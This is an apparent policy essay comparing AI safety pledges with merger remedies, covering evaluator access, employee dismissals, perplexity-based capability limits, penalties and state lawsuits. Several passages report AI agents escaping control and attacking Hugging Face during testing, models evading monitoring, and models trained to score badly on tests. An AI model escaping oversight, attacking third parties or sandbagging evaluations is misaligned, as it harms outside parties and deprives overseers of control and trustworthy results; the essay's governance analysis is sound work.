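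Evaluators can still influence a company that is willing to listen. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst harm a malicious user could do with them. It changed its method in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Müller dealt with its trustee's recommendations in a similar way, though an authority was watching it.

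The largest of the new pilots has already led to a dispute over access. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. By early December, its head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, Faisal reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

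Apollo may be right, or the two sides may have understood a preliminary agreement differently. In a merger, the Commission would decide what the commitments required and could instruct the trustee accordingly. Apollo can only ask OpenAI for more and tell the public if it refuses.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators and trustees both depend on what employees tell them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute partly about contact with METR.

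The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not publish details of what they had done.

The researchers gave a very different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. In their letter, the three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems could still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its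 short-term corporate interests. The three feared that the way the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them. A company can have good reasons to punish even a well-meant leak, and "sensitive information" at an AI developer can include material that would help an attacker. But a company can also use confidentiality rules as a pretext for punishment.

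The effect on other employees may be similar either way. They know that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR was dismissed, and that he says it was over how he communicated with them. They have not seen a public explanation of which messages were unacceptable. Employees who are unsure what they are allowed to say will probably say less to the next evaluator. Rein and Kaufman finished their interviews two months before the dismissals, and a reviewer asking the same questions today might get more guarded answers.

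The November pilots put further limits on such conversations. OpenAI has approved a list of employees who may talk to Apollo's assessors. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

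Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule helps keep employees' mistakes out of the report. But if an employee describes an undocumented decision to skip a test, OpenAI can keep the details out too by declining to confirm them. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions. A merger trustee could pass the same tip to the authority, which could demand the records.

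### Proposals for auditors and whistleblowers

Researchers who want stronger outside auditing mostly want it to start earlier and go deeper. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place a model runs. Apollo therefore proposed embedding evaluators with the same access as employees.

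The argument about access is convincing, but Apollo would gain work from its own proposal, as Hoehn might from the proposal in the EU study. Deep access can also make evaluators less independent, because people who share an office with a company's staff for months may start to adopt the staff's views. Merger trustees face the same risk, which is one reason it matters that an authority can replace them.

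Another proposal is to standardise the terms. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If other evaluators did the same, readers could see when a company gave an evaluator less access than its competitors did. This might push companies to offer better terms, although they could still refuse.

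Employees have more protection when they go to a government than when they talk to an evaluator. Under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, updated in January (OpenAI, 2026), staff may report to an outside authority without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they act in good faith. They can, for example, use the California attorney general's hotline to report a breach of the state's frontier AI law or a potentially catastrophic safety problem. But the policy counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The evaluator METR is a private non-profit, so the protection for reports to authorities probably does not cover an unapproved conversation with its researchers.

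The policy applies to anyone "providing services to OpenAI", which could include some outside evaluators. If so, an evaluator who found something alarming could report it to an authority despite having signed a confidentiality agreement. This right would be valuable but weaker than a trustee's duty, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason not to use it. A trustee has to report a breach even if it wants more work from the firm.

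In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, called OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the previous version, so it was partly praising OpenAI for taking its advice. AIWI and more than 35 co-signatories want every frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, so that outsiders can judge it and prospective employees can read it before they join.

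One modest reform would have evaluators send their unredacted reports to a public authority at the same time as to the company's board. This would add very little work to Transluce's pilot, which will produce a report for the board committee anyway. OpenAI might reasonably worry about leaks of security details, so the authority would need staff who could both understand the material and protect it. The authority would also need the power to question the evaluator, because the report alone would not show what OpenAI had declined to let the evaluator see.

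## Wording, revision and expiry

Even an evaluator with full access can only compare a company's conduct with its promises. Vague wording therefore limits what monitoring can achieve, and a company that can rewrite a promise, or wait for it to expire, may never have to break it. British officials have learned a good deal about these problems from old merger remedies, mostly those that went badly or lasted too long.

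### Vague duties and narrow duties

To prove a breach, a monitor needs to know what the firm did and what it should have done. It is hard to tell what the firm should have done when the wording is vague, as with the "business judgment" exception in Live Nation's decree and the phrase "where appropriate" in the Paris declaration.

A narrow duty is easier to check, but the firm can obey it and cause similar harm in another way, such as by cutting quality under a price cap. The CMA gives some less obvious examples. If suppliers bidding for contracts know the cap, their bids may cluster around it. A firm may also give a competitor access to a product that lacks the regulatory approval needed to sell it in Britain.

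Wording also goes out of date, because a behavioural remedy describes products, prices and contracts as they were when the firm agreed to it. The CMA found that the longer a remedy runs, the more likely it is to be misspecified. It also found that remedies are somewhat more likely to work in industries that change slowly and predictably. It drew that lesson from the merger of Arqiva and National Grid Wireless, two companies that transmitted British television and radio. If a remedy never dealt with the cause of the harm, the authority eventually has to choose between leaving an ineffective remedy in place and starting a long review.

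Wording is more likely to become obsolete the longer it stays in force and the faster the industry changes. If there is a 5% chance each year that a change in the industry makes the wording obsolete, it has a 60% chance of still fitting after ten years (0.95¹⁰). If the yearly chance is 30%, which may be low for AI, it has a 34% chance of still fitting after three years.

The White House commitments of 2023 have already become outdated in this way. They covered models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then available. That was a sensible way to pick out the riskiest models at the time, but the same wording now covers small, cheap models far from the frontier.

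### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a much more precise measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and its pretraining loss is the average over a test text. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Lower scores are better on both measures.

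OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own scores, although they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took the idea further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people, and to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

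Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures in return, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

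| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

An agreement among companies not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed something similar in OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

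Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, he thinks a developer could change its training, with almost no effort, so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong. Loss has been a useful research measure partly because developers wanted it to be low, but a limit based on loss would give them a reason to make it look high.

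Third, a limit on pretraining could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In the CMA's terms this is a distortion risk, because the limit would encourage companies to do more of a dangerous activity it does not cover.

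Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used models whose weights anyone can download to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held under a limit, a year's progress would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. The delay would probably be shorter in practice, because companies would move money and staff into kinds of training the limit didn't cover.

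Even a precise number can be hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict a page of text equally well, with a total loss of 450. One splits the page into 500 tokens and averages 0.90 per token, while the other splits it into 400 and averages about 1.13. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve that problem, but companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

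These objections are stronger against a limit based on loss alone than against Pachocki's proposal, which by Kaplan's own account was for limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies to verify the figures. Each measure has weaknesses, but several together are harder to game, because a trick that makes loss look worse would not lower the capability score. The two companies may be closer to agreement on wording than the exchange suggests, although neither has committed to a number.

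### Who can change a promise

A British firm that wants to change or end its merger undertakings must ask the CMA. By law, the CMA can vary or release them only if there has been a relevant change of circumstances. In 2004 the drug company Ivax accepted price caps on two asthma treatments. The CMA reviewed the caps in 2017, found no such change and had to keep them. It now cites the case to show why a merger authority should avoid price controls.

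This makes it hard for firms to escape an inconvenient promise, but it can also preserve a bad one. The undertakings on Centrica's gas store were more flexible. In 2016 the CMA gave the energy regulator, Ofgem, the power to adjust how much capacity Centrica had to offer, provided Centrica's storage business could show that a change was needed. This let a body that understood the industry decide on changes without a full review each time.

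AI companies can change their safety frameworks much faster than merged companies can change their undertakings. Centrica's undertakings were amended three times in 14 years, while Anthropic revised its policy eight times in under three years. Some of that difference is justified, since AI has changed far more than gas storage. But a company that signed the Seoul commitments can change its framework without convincing anyone outside the company that its published reasons are good.

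A company could keep most of this speed by letting itself tighten its rules at any time but loosen them only after giving notice and publishing an outside reviewer's opinion. It could also keep models already in training under the stricter rules. These limits would stop a company from relaxing a safeguard just as the safeguard was about to delay a product, though they would not stop it from making a bad change.

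### Fallback remedies

A fallback remedy is a harsher measure, fixed in advance, that applies if the first remedy fails. It has to be harsher because a firm that preferred the fallback would have a reason to delay or undermine the first remedy. The CMA found that in the Centrica, Arqiva and Nufarm cases, a credible fallback helped motivate the firms to carry out what they had agreed. In 2019 it found no similar use of fallbacks in the American, European or Canadian studies.

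The effect depends on how likely the firm thinks the fallback is. If keeping a promise costs £4 million and the fallback would cost £20 million, the firm saves money by keeping the promise only if it thinks the chance of the fallback is above 20%.

The outside reviewers the CMA hired for its 2023 evaluation were more doubtful. When Rentokil had to sell part of Cannon's washroom services business, it added contracts to the package until the sale went through. Rentokil chose which contracts to offer, and the fallback never applied.

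The fallback in that case protected against a failed sale, but the larger danger was a completed sale that left a weak competitor. The fallback also did not help the buyer, Citron, negotiate, because the CMA keeps fallbacks confidential, so Citron would not have known that Rentokil was under pressure. The reviewers concluded that fallbacks may give the CMA "an unwarranted degree of comfort" when it accepts a risky package.

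These findings are compatible because a fallback can motivate a reluctant firm that understands its obligations, but cannot fix a remedy that requires the wrong action or does not define failure.

Anthropic's former pause commitment worked like a fallback, except that the company itself decided when it applied. Anthropic has said that the threat of a pause gave it a reason to deny danger. A merged firm has the same reason to deny that a remedy has failed, so the authority should decide whether it has. A harsher fallback may do harm if the company controls the evidence, because the company has more to gain from ignoring problems.

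### When a promise should end

Without a sunset clause, a remedy can stay in force until somebody reviews it. In 2015 the CMA began reviewing merger remedies more than ten years old, starting with 71 structural ones from before 2005. By June 2019 it had reviewed 99 remedies, some at the request of the firms involved, and removed 72.

The CMA removed remedies that were no longer necessary as well as those that might have begun to restrict competition, and some had already lapsed, so the 73% is not a failure rate. Most of the 99 remedies were structural. If they include all 71 structural remedies from the first round, at most 28 were not structural, so at least 44 of those removed were. Structural remedies can also leave lasting obligations. The minerals company Sibelco, for example, had to sell two businesses in Fife and was then barred indefinitely from buying them back. The CMA reviewed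 that ban in 2016 and kept it.

The review shows that remedies often outlast their usefulness, and that removing them takes years of officials' time. The price controls on Coloplast had lapsed by 2017, so the CMA only had to take them off its register. Even so, the CMA considers a sunset clause appropriate for a behavioural remedy only if the need for the remedy will clearly disappear, either over a set period or after "an anticipated and well-defined event". If the need is likely to continue, a merger authority should probably insist on a divestiture or block the deal, because the firm would be free to cause the original harm once the clause took effect.

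Ten-year terms are common in recent American decrees. They are easy to administer, but the length is a convention with little connection to how long a particular danger will last. Live Nation's first decree would have expired while the company still controlled both concerts and ticketing. For AI, a ten-year term would be far too long for any technical detail, since a pledge written in 2016 would have predated ChatGPT by six years. It might be too short for a general duty to test dangerous models, because the danger may not be over by 2036.

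The White House commitments of 2023 last until regulations on substantially the same issues arrive. Apparently no such federal regulations had arrived by the end of September 2026, when the White House obtained another set of voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

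But the 2023 wording does not settle whose regulations count, or how many of the eight commitments they must cover. California's frontier AI law deals with some of the same issues. One company could argue that this law ended its commitments and another that it is still bound by all eight, and neither would be plainly wrong. The commitments anticipated the event that would end them, as the CMA advises, but did not define it well.

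### Rewriting a clause of the Paris declaration

The Paris declaration's promise on outside testing is a good candidate for a rewrite, because developers have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The version below is hypothetical and its numbers are illustrative. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that already tests AI models, would do the checking.

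| Term | Rewritten clause | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Outside evaluators get four weeks with any model that scores at least five points above the last one they tested. They finish before public release, and start within 30 days of the model's first internal use. | "Where appropriate" cannot be checked |
| Checker | The institute runs the capability test, chooses the evaluators and receives their full report. | The company judges its own compliance |
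| Revision | The company can tighten the rules at any time. To loosen them, it gives 90 days' notice and publishes the institute's opinion. Models already in training keep the old rules. | A company relaxes a rule just before it applies |
| Fallback | If the institute finds that the company skipped or cut short a test, the company withdraws the model until testing is complete. Its next two models get eight weeks of testing. | Skipping a test costs nothing |
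| End | The duty ends for a company when the institute confirms that a law requires equally demanding tests of it. The institute reviews the numbers every year. | Nobody can tell whether the promise has ended |

Anthropic's scores for its older models show how the duty would work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, 3.6 scored 133 and 3.7 scored 140. If evaluators had tested 3.5, then 3.6 would not have needed another test because it scored only three points higher, but 3.7 would have needed one because it scored ten points higher than 3.5. Measuring improvement from the last model tested, rather than the last one released, prevents a company from avoiding tests by releasing a series of four-point upgrades. A company could still train a model to score badly, so evaluators would need to examine its training as well as its results.

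The clause has no expiry date because nobody can predict when outside testing will become unnecessary. The annual review is meant to keep the numbers up to date. This is a compromise, since the CMA's experience suggests that even a well-supervised promise becomes less suitable over time.

The main drawback for a company is delay. If it trained three such models a year, it would spend up to 12 weeks a year on outside testing, twice the length of Anthropic's recent training delay, although much of this could overlap with the company's own tests. The company would also be less able to respond quickly. If it needed to replace a model with a dangerous flaw, and the replacement scored five points higher, it would have to leave the flawed model running for a month or take the service offline. An exception for emergencies would solve this, but it would start to loosen the wording again, because somebody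 would have to decide what counts as an emergency.

The testing itself would need only about 14 evaluators. Ten companies with three models each would require 120 weeks of testing a year, a little more than two teams could do. This assumes six people per team, the size of Apollo's group at OpenAI. Finding that many evaluators who are both qualified and independent may be harder than paying them.

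The fallback is weakest for models with published weights, because a company cannot withdraw them. Only the longer tests would have any effect there, and they would come too late for the model that had gone untested.

Some companies that accepted the looser text would probably refuse to sign this one. Losing a company that would never have allowed serious testing would make little difference to safety, though governments might lose some influence over it. A more serious problem is that the companies that signed would have to wait for test results while their competitors released models. OpenAI makes a similar argument for shared rules, and says that pausing work on its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports.

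One answer would be to bring the clause into force only once four of the five largest developers (say, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had signed. That would reassure the first to sign, but any two of the others could block the clause by refusing to sign. Of those five, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris.

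## Penalties and legal force

Even if every leading developer signed a precise clause, each would still need a reason to comply once breaking it became profitable. Competition authorities try to provide that reason with penalties, and a simple calculation shows how large the penalties must be.

### The price of a broken promise

A firm guided only by profit keeps a promise when

*G* < *pF* + *R*.

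Here *G* is what the firm would gain from a breach, *p* is the chance that an authority detects the breach and makes the firm pay, *F* is the penalty, and *R* is the business the firm expects to lose from damage to its reputation.

Suppose a breach would earn the firm $100 million, the chance of detection is 20%, and the firm's reputation would not suffer. The penalty then has to exceed $500 million to deter it. If the firm would pay three years later and discounts future money at 10% a year, the penalty has to exceed about $666 million ($500 million × 1.1³). A delay of eight years, roughly as long as in Live Nation's case, would raise the figure to about $1.07 billion.

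Better detection can replace a larger fine. If the chance of detection rose to 80%, an immediate penalty of just over $125 million would be enough. An expected loss of $40 million in business from a damaged reputation would also cut the required penalty, from the original $500 million to $300 million.

By this standard, Live Nation's penalty of $1 million per violation looks small. At a 20% chance of detection, it would deter only breaches worth less than $200,000, and a single concert can bring in more than that.

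The formula assumes the firm is a single decision-maker that cares only about money. Many safety researchers would object to skipping a promised test even if no penalty applied, and some would report it, which raises *p*. But an executive whose bonus depends on a launch may break a promise that the company would do better to keep, because shareholders will pay the fine.

Penalties also work poorly against irreversible harm, since a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a breach carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most $500 million, or 5% of the expected harm. To enforce a promise like this, an authority needs the power to stop the company beforehand.

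Even the largest realistic fine may not deter a developer that expects to win a race. If the developer values winning at $1 trillion and a breach would improve its chances by two percentage points, the breach is worth $20 billion to it. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $100 billion to deter the breach. The developer may also expect to be too important to punish by the time anyone finds out.

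### Sanctions for breaking a merger remedy

In the United States, the sanction depends on which agency obtained the remedy. Collins (2026), in *Unit 1B. Consent Decrees and Horizontal Divestiture Remedies*, explains that a Justice Department decree is a federal court injunction, so a firm that breaks it risks civil and criminal contempt. The FTC sues for civil penalties when a firm breaks one of its orders. It can also get an injunction against further breaches, and a firm that breaks the injunction risks contempt as well.

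The European Commission can fine a firm for breaking its merger commitments under the EU Merger Regulation. Britain's CMA had to go to court to enforce final merger undertakings until January 2025, when it gained the power to fine firms itself. The last column below shows the most a firm with annual revenue of $20 billion could pay for one violation lasting a year, excluding the daily payments that the Commission and the CMA can add.

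| Authority | Maximum fine | Other sanctions | Limit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Decided by the court, or fixed in the decree | Contempt, including prison; a longer decree | No general limit |
| FTC | $53,088 per violation per day | Injunction, then contempt | $19 million |
| European Commission | 10% of worldwide turnover | Daily payments; withdrawal of clearance | $2 billion |
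| CMA | 5% of worldwide turnover | Daily payments; court orders | $1 billion |

A single violation of an FTC order would have to last almost 26 years to cost $500 million, but the agency can count many violations at once. *Consent Decrees Under the Biden Administration* (Batts and Agnew, 2023) cites the $5 billion penalty the FTC imposed on Facebook in 2019. That case concerned privacy, so 7-Eleven's $4.5 million payment is a better guide to what a firm pays for breaking a merger order. The reported maximum in the 7-Eleven case, $77 million, equals about 1,540 days of penalties at the 2023 rate, so the company paid less than $3,000 for each of those days.

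European fines can also be far below the limit. In 2013 Microsoft paid €561 million for failing to offer users a choice of browser. That was about 1% of its annual revenue, and the rules allowed up to 10%.

Authorities seldom use the harshest sanctions. Batts and Agnew report that most enforcement of American decrees happens out of public view and ends with the agency changing or extending the settlement. Litigation is relatively rare, although courts have upheld the agencies' right to insist on compliance. Withdrawal of clearance, as in the Canal Plus and Charter cases, is rarer still. The CMA's power to fine is too new to have much of a record.

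Since 2020, the US Justice Department has tried to strengthen enforcement by requiring firms that enter a merger decree to accept a lower standard of proof, repay the department's costs if it wins an enforcement case, and agree that the decree can be extended if they violate it. Live Nation accepted similar terms that year.

The other approach was to stop accepting promises. Lina Khan, then FTC chair, told senators in 2022 that there was a problem with "companies treating FTC orders as suggestions". According to Collins, the Justice Department's antitrust division settled no merger investigation by consent decree between November 2021 and December 2024, under Jonathan Kanter. It has since resumed settlements, though it still dislikes standalone behavioural remedies. A government collecting AI pledges has no threat equivalent to refusing to settle.

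### When a safety claim becomes deception

A company's AI pledge can still acquire legal force. US law forbids companies from deceiving consumers, and the FTC can act against claims likely to mislead them about something that matters to their choices. If a developer advertises that outsiders test every model before release and then skips some of the tests, it may have broken this law.

Deception law fits claims about current practice better than promises about the future. A developer that honestly meant to pause in some situation, then changed its mind and announced the change, has probably not deceived anyone. The law is therefore more useful against developers that evade their commitments than against those that openly weaken them. Enforcement is also slow, because the FTC usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first deceptive claim. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek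 penalties if the company violates it. Facebook was already under a 2012 order when the FTC imposed the $5 billion penalty.

The FTC's work on AI safety is at an early stage. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

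Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, and said it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. Whether or not Anthropic is right about that, an agency that can choose which promises to investigate can use them against companies it dislikes.

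States have gone further by suing OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman in June 2026, accusing them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). A group of other states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas.

California's case is the most relevant to safety pledges. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but removed safeguards from the models it was testing, broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI had also told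 the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reported OpenAI's reply that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That would be a reasonable answer to a complaint only that the technology is unpredictable, but it is weaker against the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions, which the state still has to prove.

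The possible penalty depends mostly on how the court counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents and $12.5 billion if it counted five million Californians who had seen a misleading assurance, though a judge could award much less. An injunction could matter more than the money. If the court ordered OpenAI to monitor its tests as it had said it did, the company's assurances would become an obligation enforceable through contempt, much like a consent decree.

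### State laws on frontier AI

California also has a law written for this purpose, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they have much of the technical expertise, and it gives public bodies the power to verify their claims.

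SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to ignore its framework, but the company writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes the change and the reasons for it. A company can also leave its more ambitious promises out of the framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The law did not stop Anthropic from dropping the policy's pause commitment two months later.

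*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53. One probable reason is that SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Bonta sued under the state's much older unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

According to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), the legislature weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies. California may now strengthen the law. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to tighten it after the attack. Bonta and a state senator have since proposed a bill that would slow AI development with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state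 senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Under the terms agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, violators face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, starting in January 2027. Enforcement therefore cannot yet have changed anyone's conduct. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A comprehensive federal bill is before Congress.

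### The EU's code of practice

The European Union connects a voluntary code to a compulsory law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out in more detail how to do this. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, while others must show it another way.

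This arrangement removes much of the benefit of refusing to sign. Meta refused in 2025, but the act still applies to it. By contrast, a company that stayed out of the Paris Call took on no duties.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the limit is $600 million. A fine of that size would deter the $100 million breach in the earlier example if the company expected to pay at once. If it expected to pay three years later, the fine would be equivalent to $451 million today, which would be too small to deter the breach.

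Merger control suggests some caution about this power, because firms still break merger commitments even though the Commission's maximum fine for doing so is more than three times as high. Four months is also too short to judge how the Commission will use its new power.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The closest AI equivalent of a behavioural merger remedy comes from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The business's parent is a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and operating in California. The attorneys general of both states supervise nonprofits and could have challenged the plan in court. Like merging firms, OpenAI therefore needed the authorities not to oppose its plan.

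Like merging firms, OpenAI also improved its offer. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed this after pressure from both attorneys general. Delaware's review lasted more than a year, and the state hired its own lawyers and financial adviser.

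Under the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model's risk is within the company's own thresholds. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a director of the company.

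The agreement also requires senior company staff to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet the office twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. A San Francisco court settles disputes. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone.

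These terms are much firmer than any summit pledge, but they lack several features of a good merger remedy, including a penalty, a monitoring trustee and a fallback remedy. The safety committee has the power to stop a release, but the agreement does not specify when it must do so. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before changing the committee's authority, but does not need his consent. The nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up.

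Some of the wording is also vague. OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others, which it could satisfy with almost any measure.

OpenAI has met at least one deadline. The agreement gave it a year to appoint a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks early. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* correctly complains that this was the bare minimum, but the appointment still met the requirement. Its more serious point is that the nonprofit's other nine directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people overseeing the company also run it. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had already called the nonprofit's control "illusory" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

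The Hugging Face attack, nine months after the agreement, was a harder test. A power to halt releases could not have prevented it, because the models were still in testing. But the safety committee also oversees development and could have required better containment.

The regular meetings did not give Bonta all the information he wanted. His office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Under the agreement, the attorney general is to receive "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, but not the access to records and staff that a merger trustee would have.

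Bonta's November suit also relies on laws that apply to any company rather than on the agreement. Most of the conditions concern who makes decisions, and OpenAI can comply with those even when the decisions turn out badly. In the terms used for merger remedies, those conditions could be fully implemented but still ineffective.

According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the attorneys general's decision not to object to the restructuring expressly depends on OpenAI meeting their conditions, and they can still go to court if it breaks them. But they had the most influence before the restructuring, as regulators do before a merger. Reversing it now would disrupt investors and employees who relied on it, and selling shares to the public would make reversal even harder.

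### Procurement and private contracts

Customers can make a pledge binding by writing it into a contract. A hospital buying an AI system could require outside testing before each update, with the right to cancel and recover its money if the developer skips the testing. The hospital wouldn't have to prove that the developer deceived it.

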